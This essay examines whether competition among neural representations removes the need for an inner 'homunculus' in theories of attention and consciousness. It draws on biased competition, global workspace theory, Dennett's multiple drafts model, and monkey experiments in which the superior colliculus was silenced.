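# Does competition remove the homunculus from models of attention and consciousness?

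## What the homunculus objection says about attention

Attention is the capacity to favour some of the information that reaches the senses over the rest. In the usual example, which psychologists call the cocktail party problem, two people at a party talk at once, and a listener follows one and misses most of what the other says. Both voices reach both ears as one mixed sound, so a theory of attention has to explain what in the listener favours one voice over the other.

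Neuroscientists can already describe much of what happens after a listener has picked a voice to follow. *Listening in complex acoustic scenes* (2020) reviews experiments in which people followed one of several talkers while researchers recorded their brain activity, from outside the head or with electrodes inside it. The followed voice dominated the response of the auditory cortex, the region that processes sound, so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct that voice from the response to the mixture as if it had been playing alone. *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* (2020) summarises work by Ding and Simon, who found that the followed voice could dominate the response even when the ignored voice was louder.

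Attention may work by simply boosting neural activity. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) gave an artificial neural network adjustable gains, which multiply the activity of units that respond to particular features of sound. They optimised it to recognise the speech of one cued talker in party scenes. They did not train it to imitate people, yet it performed much as people do across a wide range of real-world conditions. MIT News presented this as the first study to show that the boost is enough to explain how the brain follows one voice among many. But the boost is enough only for a system that already has its cue. The experimenters told the network which talker to follow, whereas a listener at a party has to decide that without being told.

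### Regress and circularity

A natural answer is that some part of the brain hears both voices, knows which one belongs to the friend, and turns that one up. This invites the homunculus objection (from the Latin for "little man"), the charge that a theory explains an ability by giving that same ability to an inner part. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) credits the philosopher Anthony Kenny with the term "homunculus fallacy", but the worry is much older. Descartes warned readers of his work on vision not to imagine a second pair of eyes inside the brain looking at the images on the retina, but he then suggested that the soul could look at them.

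One form of the objection is a regress. The inner listener hears two voices and must pick one, just like the person at the party. If the person needed an inner chooser, so does the inner listener, and so does the next chooser inside that. In *Cause and Effect Theories of Attention* (2002), Fernandez-Duque and Johnson find this regress in theories that treat attention as a limited supply of mental energy. The most influential of these is psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973). In these theories, a central executive gives the supply to whichever tasks need it. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue that until somebody explains how the executive decides, one control mechanism only requires another.

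The other form of the objection is circularity. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2009), in *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention*, raises it against accounts in which a supervisor in the brain controls what a person attends to. In *On Executive Attention*, a commentary on her article, the philosopher Andy Clark quotes her general statement of the fault, which is to explain what a whole mechanism can do by supposing that one of its parts can already do it. In her example, an arithmetic teacher tells a class to pay attention. A pupil obeys, and brain processes suited to sums take over from processes suited to daydreaming. Stinson thinks the difficulty lies in explaining what the pupil did to bring about that switch. If we answer that some part of the pupil's brain directed the attention, we assume what needed explaining, and so "we haven't explained much".

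Balderas Rosas treats regress and circularity as alternative descriptions of one defect, which is that an appeal to the homunculus explains nothing. That diagnosis is fair, but a theorist could end the regress without removing the circularity. If the theorist stipulated that the inner chooser has no further chooser inside it, the explanation would still rest on an unexplained act of choosing. Both charges are answered only if the inner part can do much less than the person can. This is the idea behind "discharging" a homunculus, which means replacing a clever inner part with simpler parts until only mechanisms that need no intelligence remain.

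The scope of the objection is disputed. Clark sees two possible claims in Stinson's argument. The modest one is that models should not assign the whole human ability to attend to a box labelled "executive control", and Clark thinks nobody should dispute this. The ambitious one is that no brain region could ever be the source of executive control, because directing attention is something that people do, just as only a person breathes, even though the lungs inflate. Clark resists the ambitious claim because he thinks a circuit can help make up a person's act of attending without attending to anything itself.

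The modest claim is the one that matters for theories of competition. The ambitious claim, if it were right, would count against any theory that says the brain directs attention, whether by an executive or by competition, regardless of the details of the mechanism. Balderas Rosas gives the two issues different names. She follows the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker in using "mereological fallacy" for the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole animal, and she reserves "homunculus problem" for explanations that don't explain anything.

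### The judge and the audience

The little man at the party picks a voice and then listens to it. The first job makes him a judge, meaning an inner part that receives the candidate contents, compares them by some standard and picks one. The second makes him an audience, meaning whatever then receives and uses the chosen content. The two roles are easy to confuse because one figure fills both in the story.

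The familiar picture of attention as a spotlight has a separate place for each. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson, who study how metaphors guide attention research, set it out as a mapping from stage lighting to the mind:

| On the stage | In the mind |
|---|---|
| The lamp | The orienting system, which moves attention about |
| The light it gives | Attention itself |
| The agent who controls the light | The executive system |
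| The agent who sees | The awareness system |
| Everything the light could reach | The whole space of representations |
| The patch now lit | The representations now attended to |

The spotlight metaphor implies a judge who controls the light and an audience who sees what it illuminates. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue that researchers draw predictions from this metaphor and test them, while granting that no researcher thinks attention is literally a lamp. For example, someone who works a spotlight stands apart from both the beam and the stage, so researchers looked for a control system separate from the sensory areas. They found a network of cortical areas that takes part in moving attention from place to place, and its activity does not depend on whether anything appears at the attended spot.

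This does not identify the judge, because knowing where a control signal comes from does not explain how the network settles on the friend's voice over the stranger's. Stinson makes a similar complaint about attempts to find an executive director in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. She argues that the evidence supports such a director only under dubious assumptions. The computer models meant to back those assumptions either beg the question or leave out the directing cause they were meant to capture.

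The audience has a better-known name. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the place where it would sit the Cartesian theatre. Dennett and Kinsbourne, in *Time and the Observer* (1992), describe it as a supposed spot in the brain where "it all comes together" and an inner observer takes in the result. Descartes put the spot in the pineal gland, which lies on the brain's midline and has no left or right twin, and he thought that the immaterial mind viewed the show from there. Few scientists now believe in that viewer. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that many have kept the theatre all the same, and they label the resulting view "Cartesian materialism". (Balderas Rosas ties the theatre to dualism, the belief in a separate mental substance, but the people whom Dennett and Kinsbourne want to correct are mostly materialists.)

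Dennett and Kinsbourne give two arguments against the idea that consciousness happens at one place in the brain. The first concerns timing. Signals reach different parts of the brain at different moments, so signal A may reach one region before signal B and another region after it. The order of arrival could fix the order of experience only if signals became conscious on reaching one particular region, and nothing in the brain's anatomy marks such a region. The second argument applies the homunculus regress to the observer. If a conscious subsystem takes over the tasks that Descartes gave to the soul, either its workings stay mysterious or they break down into further subsystems that repeat what other parts of the brain already do. They propose instead that once a specialised part has detected a feature, no master observer needs to detect it again.

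People confuse the judge with the audience partly because the theatre's audience also judges, in a sense, by determining what the contents are and in what order they happened. But it does so after the contents have arrived, whereas the judge at the party decides which voice gets in. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) rejects both a king who hands out power and a viewer who only watches, writing that the brain has "no King, no Official Viewer of the State Television Program".

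A theorist can therefore reject the inner theatre and keep the judge, or the reverse. A brain without a theatre might still contain a part that compares the two voices and sends the better one to memory and speech. The voices might also compete without a judge, and the winner might then be presented to an inner viewer whose understanding nobody has explained. Stinson accuses philosophers who deny that attention has a homunculus problem of sliding between different senses of "Cartesian error". Someone who rejected the theatre and concluded that the judge was gone too would be making that kind of slide.

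### Cause, effect and hybrid theories

Fernandez-Duque and Johnson sort theories of attention by whether they treat attention as a cause or an effect. In cause theories, a mechanism of attention acts on perception and changes how well the brain processes a stimulus. These theories include those that describe attention as a spotlight or a limited supply of mental energy, and most of the theories that have attracted the homunculus objection. Effect theories treat attention as a by-product of many perceptual processes that run at once and interfere with one another. One representation ends up more active than the competing representations, and "attending" is the name for that outcome.

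Competition is the central idea of the effect theories, and avoiding the homunculus is a large part of its appeal. In binocular rivalry, for example, an experimenter shows a different image to each eye, and the viewer sees the two images alternate every few seconds instead of blending. Researchers usually explain this as a contest between two sets of neural responses, with one dominant and the other suppressed at any given time. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson write that an effect theorist who is asked who decides the winner must answer "nobody". A representation wins by rising above a threshold, typically in a network whose units inhibit one another.

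Cause theories and effect theories of attention can make different predictions about brain damage. After an injury to the right parietal lobe, some patients with neglect, who tend to miss things on one side, respond very slowly when a target appears somewhere other than where a cue led them to expect it. Spotlight theorists attribute this to trouble disengaging attention from its old place. Competition theorists hold that the undamaged side of the brain now outweighs the damaged one. The two accounts differ on what happens when both sides are damaged. If the spotlight depends on the parietal lobes, damage to both should make disengaging at least as hard. In 1994, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues built a network in which units for the left and right halves of the visual field inhibit each other. The network shows the difficulty after damage to one side but not after damage to both, because damage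 to both preserves the balance between them.

Pure effect theories, however, have trouble explaining how people listen at a party. If only the strength of the incoming signals decided the contest, the louder voice would win, but Ding and Simon's listeners could follow a quieter one. Hybrid theories deal with this by adding a top-down bias, a signal from current goals that strengthens some candidates before or during the contest. The leading example is biased competition, which the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan put forward in 1995. This bias makes the theory far more plausible as an account of human listening, but its proponents then have to explain where the bias comes from.

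### The global workspace, rankings and competitions

Selection is just as central to global workspace theory, a leading account of how a content becomes conscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars, whom Dennett quotes, described the mind in 1988 as a "distributed society of specialists" that share a working memory. The specialists are processes with narrow jobs, such as recognising a face or parsing a sentence, and they work in parallel and unconsciously. The shared memory, called the global workspace, can hold very little at a time, so most of what they produce never gets in. Whatever does get in is sent to all the specialists at once, which workspace theorists call broadcast. In Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache's neural version of the theory, attentional amplification draws neurons across the whole brain into one coherent state, and the content of that state becomes available for categorising,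 remembering, evaluating and acting. The theory thus leaves room for a judge who decides what enters the workspace, and the specialists that receive the broadcast might amount to an audience. Baars himself compares the mind to a theatre and includes a director backstage.

There are at least two ways to control such an entrance. One is a ranking module, a single component that receives every candidate's score, ranks the candidates and passes on the top one or few. A score is a number or level of activity that sets a candidate's strength. Another is a competition, in which the candidates act on each other and no component holds the full list.

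Suppose the friend's voice starts with a strength of 7 and the stranger's with 5. A ranking module would compare the two numbers and forward the friend's voice. In a competition, each voice might instead lose half of its rival's current strength at every step. After one step, the friend's voice is at 4.5 and the stranger's is at 1.5. After two, the friend's is at 3.75 and the stranger's is at zero. Only the friend's voice remains, and no part of the system has compared the two strengths to select it.

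The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on attention distinguishes a simple race from a struggle. In a race, each competitor does its own processing, and the one with the highest value on some common measure wins. In a struggle, the competitors also suppress one another. According to the entry, the best current theories start from a race and add some mutual struggle and some top-down control. A race looks harder to explain without a homunculus, because the competitors don't affect one another and something has to register which one won.

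In the worked example the ranking module and the competition choose the same voice from the same starting numbers. Whether the competition has nonetheless got rid of the homunculus turns on four questions:

1. Does anything compare the candidates? The voices in the struggle never met a judge, but the rule by which they weaken each other does the work of a comparison, and it is open to argument whether that difference matters.
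2. Where do the scores come from? The friend's voice won because it began at 7. If a clever inner part had to recognise the friend and hand out the 7, the choice was over before the contest began.
3. How does the right content come to win? The listener wanted to hear the friend, and a contest that reliably serves such wants without any part that knows what they are needs an explanation for its good results.
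4. What uses the winner? Dennett's version of this question is "And Then What Happens?", and an answer that sends the friend's voice to an inner listener who understands it has brought the little man back as an audience.

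## The view that competition leaves a judge nothing to do

Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that nothing in the listener's brain has to choose between the friend's voice and the stranger's, because the interaction between the two sets of neural responses is itself the choice. They accept that people attend to things but deny that this requires a part of the brain that does the choosing. The best-developed version of this view is biased competition, and researchers can observe the basic form of this competition in a single neuron presented with two stimuli.

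### Two stimuli and one neuron

In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) describe attention as "an emergent property of slow, competitive interactions" that go on across the whole visual field at once, rather than as a spotlight that scans a scene item by item. An emergent property arises from how a system's parts interact, much as a traffic jam arises from the movements of cars without anyone directing it.

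Objects compete because neurons are a limited resource. Each visual neuron responds only to objects in one patch of the view, its receptive field. Along the pathway for recognising objects, these fields grow from about 0.2 degrees of visual angle in the first cortical area to about 25 degrees in the last. A thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees. A large field often contains several objects, which makes the neuron's firing rate ambiguous. In Desimone and Duncan's example, a colour-sensitive cell that added up light across its whole field might respond the same way to one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. The cell's response is informative about an object only if that object controls it.

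In 1985, Moran and Desimone trained monkeys to judge a stimulus at one location and ignore another elsewhere. When both fell inside the receptive field of a cell in V4, an area midway along the pathway, the cell responded mainly to the target, as if its field had shrunk around the target. When one of the two lay outside the field, attention made no difference to the cell's response. If attention worked like a spotlight, it should enhance the response to the attended location in both cases, whereas a bias that only resolves competition should have no effect when the stimuli aren't competing. Later evidence made this contrast less clear. In 1993, Motter found attention effects with only one stimulus in the field, although he had crowded the rest of the display with distractors, which may have increased the competition.

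In *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (1999), Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone studied competition first without the bias and then with it. They began with 18 V4 neurons in a monkey that only had to keep its eyes on a fixed point. Each neuron's receptive field contained one coloured bar (the reference), another bar (the probe) or both. One neuron fired at about 11.8 spikes per second for the reference alone and 4.5 for a yellow probe alone. It fired at 5.3 for the pair, so adding the probe more than halved its response to the reference. A green probe that drew 17.8 spikes per second alone raised the response to 13.8. Across all the neurons, the response to a pair was roughly an average of the responses to each bar alone. Adding a probe significantly changed the response in 83 cases, and in 71 of them the response moved towards what the probe alone produced.

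The team then had three monkeys attend to one location at a time. When the monkeys attended elsewhere, the two bars had about equal weight in the average. In V4, the probe's weight rose to 83% when a monkey attended to the probe and fell to 21% when it attended to the reference. These figures overstate the typical effect because they come only from the pairs of bars for which attention made a statistically significant difference, a little under half of those tested.

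No part of the model that Reynolds and colleagues built to explain these results inspects both bars. Each bar excites the recorded neuron to some degree and also inhibits it to some degree, through cells in between. If *E* is the total excitation and *I* the total inhibition, the neuron settles at a firing rate of

*y* = *BE* / (*E* + *I* + *A*)

where *B* is its maximum rate and *A* is a constant for the natural decay of activity. The team set *B* to 1 and *A* to 0.2. Suppose one bar excites the neuron with a weight of 0.8 and inhibits it with a weight of 0.2, and the other bar does the reverse. Alone, the first bar brings the neuron to 67% of its maximum and the second brings it to 17%. Together they bring it to 45%. Attention enters the model as a fivefold increase in both weights of the attended bar. Attending to the first bar then takes the neuron to 68%, and attending to the second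 takes it to 29%. The attended bar wins because it supplies most of the mixture, and at no step does anything rank the two. But the modellers put in the factor of five by hand, and they say that they do not know how the brain produces it. What decides which bar receives it is a further matter, and critics of the theory have concentrated on it.

The competition also takes time. Desimone and Duncan describe an experiment in which Chelazzi and colleagues showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, a pair of pictures, from which the monkeys had to look at the one that matched. In the inferior temporal cortex, at the far end of the pathway, cells tuned to either picture responded at first, whichever was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, the cells tuned to the wrong picture had gone quiet. Cells tuned to the right picture had an early advantage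 because they had been firing slightly more during the delay, when there was nothing to see. Desimone and Duncan suggest that this extra firing may be the neural trace of an "attentional template", a short-term description of what the task requires.

These recordings do not rule out a spotlight. Desimone and Duncan concede that the early response to both pictures might come from a spotlight that switches between them too fast for the recordings to show. They reply that memory mechanisms already known in this area are enough to explain the data. Their better argument is about timing. When people see two letters in succession, the first interferes with the second for several hundred milliseconds. If a spotlight spent about 50 milliseconds on each item, people should be able to take in the second letter almost immediately after the first, so the long interference fits a slow contest better than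 a fast scan.

A whole animal, unlike a single neuron, has to recognise, locate and reach for the same object, so contests in dozens of brain areas have to agree. Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, propose that these contests are linked, so that sensory and motor systems converge on one object and each works on a different aspect of it. If an object that gains an advantage in one system also gains support in the others, the systems can reach agreement without a coordinator.

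Lesion studies in monkeys give this idea some support. As in Cohen's network, damage to both sides does less harm than damage to one. Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex on one side tend to look towards that side when stimuli appear on both, and damaging the same region on the other side corrects the tendency. If this region were the judge, we would not expect further damage to help. However, a judge elsewhere in the brain that compared signals from the two hemispheres would also become less biased once both signals had weakened. The lesions therefore count against a judge in the parietal cortex more than against judges in general.

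### Attention as an effect

Desimone and Duncan's contest is mostly among objects. In 2014, Richard Krauzlis, Anil Bollimunta, Fabrice Arcizet and Lupeng Wang proposed a contest among "states", their term for interpretations of the animal's whole situation. Their title, "Attention as an effect not a cause", summarises the thesis. "There is no such thing as attention" (2011) had already criticised researchers for turning attention into a thing and then treating it as a cause.

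A state combines sensory input with the animal's needs and knowledge, and it includes a policy for what to do next. Krauzlis and his co-authors place the contest between states in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain best known for helping to select movements. Different inputs support different states. Once one state dominates, the inputs that support it have the most influence on what the animal perceives and does, and "attention" is a name for this unequal influence. At the party, the state "I am talking with my friend" might beat the state "somebody over there is calling me". The friend's voice would then guide the listener's replies because it belongs to the winning state, without any earlier step in which something selected that voice and turned it up.

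Krauzlis and his co-authors, quoted in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning* (Guarino, 2018), see an advantage in "eliminating the need to find the homunculus that aims the spotlight". They also point to honeybees, frogs and zebrafish, which have no cortex but show signs of attention, so an elaborate cortical executive cannot be necessary for every kind of selection.

Coubard (2015), in *Attention is complex*, accepts much of this but thinks the paper's title goes too far. He counts 32 of its 102 references on selection, one on the control of attention and none on vigilance, and concludes that the model covers only selection, mainly in space. He adds that signals from the prefrontal cortex still shape which states can compete. That makes the theory a hybrid in the sense of Fernandez-Duque and Johnson, with attention partly an effect and partly a cause. Coubard's criticism narrows the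 claim without putting a judge back into the basal ganglia. A contest among states might explain how one interpretation comes to dominate, but not how the brain sets the terms of the contest.

### Silencing the superior colliculus

Much of the evidence behind this theory comes from the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain that contains a map of visual space and helps steer the eyes and head. *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013) reviews experiments showing that the colliculus also matters for attention when the eyes stay still.

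In the most striking of these, Lovejoy and Krauzlis trained two monkeys to hold their gaze on a central point while four patches of moving dots appeared around it. A coloured ring had marked the relevant patch. After a delay, some of the dots in that patch drifted together for 160 milliseconds in one of four directions, while dots in the opposite patch, the foil, drifted in a different direction. The monkeys had to report the direction in the marked patch with an eye movement or, in a separate version, a button press.

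The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the part of the colliculus that maps the marked patch. Correct answers fell from about 70% to about 20%, and answers that matched the foil rose from about 20% to about 70%. Answers that matched neither patch did not become more common. The monkeys could evidently still see motion and were still trying to report it, but they reported the motion in the wrong patch. When only one patch was on the screen, they did only somewhat worse than before the injection. The button version gave the same pattern, so the problem wasn't just with eye movements.

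Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, found that silencing the colliculus severely impaired monkeys' attention while they watched for a change in motion. Yet neurons in MT and MST, two areas of visual cortex that process motion and supply the signals the task depends on, still responded more strongly to the attended stimulus, just as they had before. If the colliculus determined which patch the visual cortex boosts, silencing it should have weakened that boost.

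This result is surprising if attention is simply that boost. Boosting the right features was enough to follow a talker in the simulated party that Griffith and colleagues built, but these monkeys still failed to use the right information when the boost in visual cortex was intact. The result is also a problem for a version of biased competition in which visual cortex resolves the competition alone. A later stage has to use the favoured signals, and that stage depends on the colliculus.

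The basal ganglia are a plausible candidate. *Covert spatial selection in primate basal ganglia* (2018) found that neurons in the caudate nucleus, one of the inputs to the basal ganglia, strongly favour the location of the relevant stimulus even when the animal makes no movement. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* (2020) showed that this preference depends on output from the colliculus. The experimenters suggest that silencing the colliculus disturbs how the basal ganglia process the relevance of a stimulus.

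Guarino treats the 2012 result as a challenge to the idea that the colliculus selects the target, and he presents the contest among states as the alternative to looking for another control centre. The experiments separate selection from the boost in visual cortex, but they don't show whether a contest or a judge makes the selection. If a judge in the basal ganglia relied on the colliculus for information about location, silencing the colliculus would produce the same errors and leave MT and MST just as unaffected.

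Later work has also complicated the claim that the cortex keeps its attention signals when the colliculus is silenced. Brain scans of monkeys showed that silencing the colliculus sharply reduces the effects of attention in a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe. Silencing that region itself causes a similar failure of attention. *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS* (Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) reports that the firing of individual neurons there, and in the frontal eye fields at the front of the brain, also depends less on attention when the colliculus is silenced. The intact signals that Zénon and Krauzlis found in MT and MST are therefore not typical of the cortex as a whole.

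In *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) found that silencing either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus could impair attention. This is hard to reconcile with a single seat of selection. It fits a network of mutually dependent areas, but it also makes it less likely that the competition is confined to the basal ganglia.

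### Drafts and fame

Dennett arrived at a similar view by rejecting the idea of an inner audience. In the multiple drafts model, which he set out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), specialist circuits across the brain produce many partial accounts, or drafts, of what is going on. Most have small, brief effects and disappear, but others "get promoted to further functional roles" in quick succession. A draft gains influence because a temporary coalition of specialists supports it, not because an editor selects it, and the coalition soon gives way to another.

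Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the absence of an editor with an illusion. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green spot flashes nearby. People often report a single spot that moved across and turned green on the way. The brain had no information about the green spot before the second flash. It may therefore seem that either the brain delayed the experience until it had all the information, or the viewer saw two separate flashes and then misremembered them. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that there is no fact of the matter, because both answers assume a moment when one version becomes official, and a brain that constantly revises its drafts has no such moment.

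By 2001 Dennett preferred to compare consciousness with fame. A content becomes conscious by gaining influence over memory, speech and action at the expense of its rivals, much as a person becomes famous by affecting many other people. The content doesn't move to a special place or change into a special medium. Someone who has all those effects on other people is already famous, and nobody has to award the fame. Fame also takes time, so someone who was "famous" for a second and whom nobody remembered or mentioned afterwards was never famous. On this comparison a judge has nothing to do, because a content wins by gaining influence and winning consists in having that influence. But the comparison requires others for the content to influence, which is why Dennett has to say what happens next.

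Guarino thinks that Dennett and Krauzlis describe the same process, and he uses an idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb to connect them. A cell assembly is a set of neurons that excite one another and so tend to fire together. An active assembly also suppresses other assemblies. The correspondence runs roughly as follows:

| Dennett | Guarino's neural counterpart | Krauzlis |
|---|---|---|
| A draft | An active cell assembly | Part of the support for a state |
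| A coalition of specialists | Assemblies that strengthen one another and link an object to an action | A candidate state |
| The winning coalition | The assembly that currently dominates in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia | The current state |
| A succession of coalitions | A series of winning assemblies | A linked chain of states |

In Guarino's account, learning makes the winners sensible. When an action turns out well, the chemical messenger dopamine strengthens the connections behind it, so the assemblies that led to the reward become more likely to win in similar circumstances. Guarino calls this, in Dennett's phrase, a "strange inversion of reasoning", in which a process has competence without comprehension. Attentive behaviour comes from associations the animal has learned, and no part of the animal needs to understand what is worth attending to.

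Krauzlis's theory matches Dennett's model well on whether there is a judge, but less well on where the competition happens. Dennett holds that coalitions can form anywhere and denies that everything comes together at one point, whereas in Krauzlis's theory the competing states meet in the basal ganglia. A critic could fairly ask whether the basal ganglia then work as a central switch. Dennett would presumably answer that a place where contests are settled need not contain anyone who settles them, but that is a weaker claim than the original one that there is no such place.

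### Ignition

Workspace theorists hold that when a content wins the competition, its entry to the global workspace comes with ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining rise in activity across much of the brain. The rise either happens fully or fails. Feedback can produce this all-or-none pattern, although a gatekeeper who admitted only contents above a certain strength would produce it too.

Suppose a group of neurons feeds its activity back into itself, so that at each step its activity becomes the square of its previous value, divided by 10, up to a maximum of 20. If it starts at 9, it falls to 8.1, then 6.6, then 4.3, and continues toward zero. If it starts at 11, it climbs to 12.1, then 14.6, then reaches 20 and stays there. The threshold is 10 because the feedback exactly maintains the activity at that level, and no component stores that number or compares the activity with it.

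In their 2005 review *Consciousness*, Maia and Cleeremans argue that the computer models of the workspace are models of biased competition. Their example is a network that Dehaene and colleagues built to explain the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one target often miss a second that follows soon after. The network has four stages and a separate pathway for each target, and the pathways inhibit each other in the top two stages. The first target sets off activity that spreads through all four stages and sustains itself for a while. If the second target arrives during that time, this activity suppresses it in the top two stages, and the network never fully processes it.

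The first target wins in this network because it came first, not because anything judges it more important. The network contains no goal, and its only top-down influence is activity left over from the earlier target. That makes it about as pure a case of selection without a judge as the literature offers, but its range is narrow. A network that favours whatever arrived first could not, for example, follow a friend's voice through a noisy party. Maia and Cleeremans point out that this network lacks the sustained bias from the prefrontal cortex that other models include, and its builders agree that they would need such a bias to explain a wider range of results.

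Experiments on people do find signs of a threshold. In 2007, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene showed volunteers a digit followed by a mask, a pattern that can make the digit invisible, and varied the time between the two. When that time was just long enough for people to start reporting the digit, there was a jump in the brain activity that occurred across frontal, parietal and temporal areas more than about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared. Earlier activity did not show that jump.

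If ignition is all-or-none, responses to identical stimuli near the threshold should be bimodal, meaning that they fall into two distinct kinds with few in between. Sergent and colleagues tested this in 2021 by playing faint sounds in noise while they recorded electrical activity from the scalp. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, the same stimulus led to strong, sustained activity on some trials and not on others. The split appeared even when the listeners had no task. If it had appeared only during a task, it might have come from deciding on and giving an answer rather than from the sound.

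The Cogitate Consortium put ignition to a harder test in a large adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on predictions in advance. Its results, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested the neuronal workspace against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's causal structure is unified and places the main basis of consciousness towards the back of the cortex. The teams scanned or recorded from 256 people who viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

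Some results supported the workspace theory. The teams could read the category of a picture from activity in the inferior frontal cortex, and frontal areas synchronised with early visual areas in a way that depended on what the person saw. But frontal activity carried little information about some features that viewers plainly experienced, such as the direction a face was pointing. Workspace theorists had also predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared, because the content of the workspace should then change, and the teams mostly did not find one. Integrated information theory also failed a test, since areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised for as long as the theory predicted.

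The missing second ignition is a serious problem for the claim that every change in conscious content involves an ignition, but less of a problem for selection by competition. All the pictures were clearly visible, so the experiment did not compare contents that won a competition with contents that lost. The viewers may also have paid little attention when a picture disappeared. Mutual inhibition could select contents even if frontal ignition accompanied only some of them. The threshold experiments are better evidence here, and they support a sudden transition but don't show what causes it. The models show that feedback and inhibition can produce such a transition unaided.

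### The anti-homuncular turn in vision science

Some vision scientists have recently begun to question whether their theories need a selective mechanism of attention at all. Ruth Rosenholtz, who studies peripheral vision, argues in a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that many findings attributed to attention come from the way vision loses information away from the centre of gaze. A target among similar shapes, for example, may be hard to find because peripheral vision jumbles it with its neighbours, and in that case a spotlight with limited capacity isn't needed to explain the slow search. She puts more emphasis on selection at a late stage, among the tasks a person might perform on what they see.

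Morsella, Brauer and colleagues (2025) welcome the article as a "groundbreaking, anti-homuncular view" in *Attention, the homunculus, and the Greek theater effect*, one of the replies published in November 2025. They connect it with the proposal that attention is an effect, and with research on dreams, blind spots in the visual field and anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own disability.

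Krauzlis (2025), one of the main advocates of the view that attention is an effect, does not think the evidence shows that all selection happens at the end of the process. In *Interactions between cortical and subcortical circuits for visual attention*, he agrees that circuits through the midbrain act on stages later than early visual cortex, which fits Rosenholtz's emphasis on tasks. But he thinks the same findings are also consistent with changes to basic visual features at an early stage, and with flexible pooling of visual signals later on.

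Morsella and colleagues name two possible causes of attention, "priority signals and task sets". A priority signal marks one stimulus as more important than another, and a task set is the brain's readiness to do one task rather than another. Competition can produce the right result only if both favour the right things, and a sceptic about competition will ask what determines which things they favour.

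## The view that competition only moves the judge

Critics of the view that competition removes the homunculus accept that two voices can compete without a judge, but they object that the contest explains only the last step of the choice. If a friend's voice starts with an advantage, whatever gave it that advantage has already chosen, and the theory has only moved the judge to an earlier stage.

### The dilemma

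The critics pose a dilemma about what drives the contest. Suppose the incoming sounds alone drive it, and the stranger's voice is now louder, at 7 against the friend's 5. If each voice loses half of its rival's current strength at every step, as in the earlier example, the friend's voice reaches zero in two steps, however much the listener wants to hear it. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson call this the chief problem for pure effect theories. A system that only responds to its input should always attend to the most salient stimulus, but people can attend to less salient ones.

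Now suppose that a goal signal adds 3 to the friend's voice. The friend's voice starts at 8 and the stranger's at 7, and the stranger's reaches zero on the third step. The same rule would have favoured the stranger if the extra 3 had gone there, and a bonus of only 1 would have left the friend's voice weaker than the stranger's. The result matches the listener's wishes only if a strong enough signal goes to the right voice, and the critics want to know what sends it there. If the answer is another contest, they can ask the same question about that contest.

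The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A National Science Foundation summary of work by the psychologist Gordon Logan describes a formal model of control in which only the environment caused thoughts and actions. The model fitted human performance surprisingly well, which suggested that at least some behaviour needs no top-down control. The scope of this result depends on what counts as the environment. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue that top-down influences must be somewhat independent of bottom-up ones, since otherwise stimuli would entirely control behaviour. But a listener needs independence only from the sounds arriving now to follow the quieter voice. If the host asked her an hour ago to look after a shy guest, that request was a stimulus too, and her memory of it could outweigh the louder voice. Competition theorists therefore have good reason to look to memory to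 explain the bias.

### What hybrid theories leave undecided

Biased competition includes the goal signal, so Fernandez-Duque and Johnson class it as a hybrid of cause and effect theories. It is partly an effect theory because objects compete for receptive fields and "attention" names the result. For example, a new object produces a larger response in visual cortex and so gains an advantage without any instruction. The theory is also partly a cause theory, because a template held in memory can activate the neurons that respond to a target before the target appears, and can override the result that the stimuli alone would have produced.

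Supporters of the theory say that it avoids the homunculus because the top-down influence comes from separate feedback loops, each with its own domain, rather than from a central executive. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson conclude that the homunculus problem remains, for two reasons. The loops have to act together, since a loop that favours red things and a loop that favours things on the left are of little use if they serve different searches. Something also still has to allocate the bias, "even if the homunculus is replaced by a multitude of homunculi".

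The linked contests that Duncan, Humphreys and Ward propose partly close the first gap. The second gap stays open because these contests could converge just as smoothly on the wrong object. Coubard finds the same gap in the contest among states that Krauzlis and his co-authors describe. In that theory, signals from the prefrontal cortex may increase the number of states an animal can learn, along with the values attached to them. Coubard writes that how the brain decides on this influence "remains a mystery".

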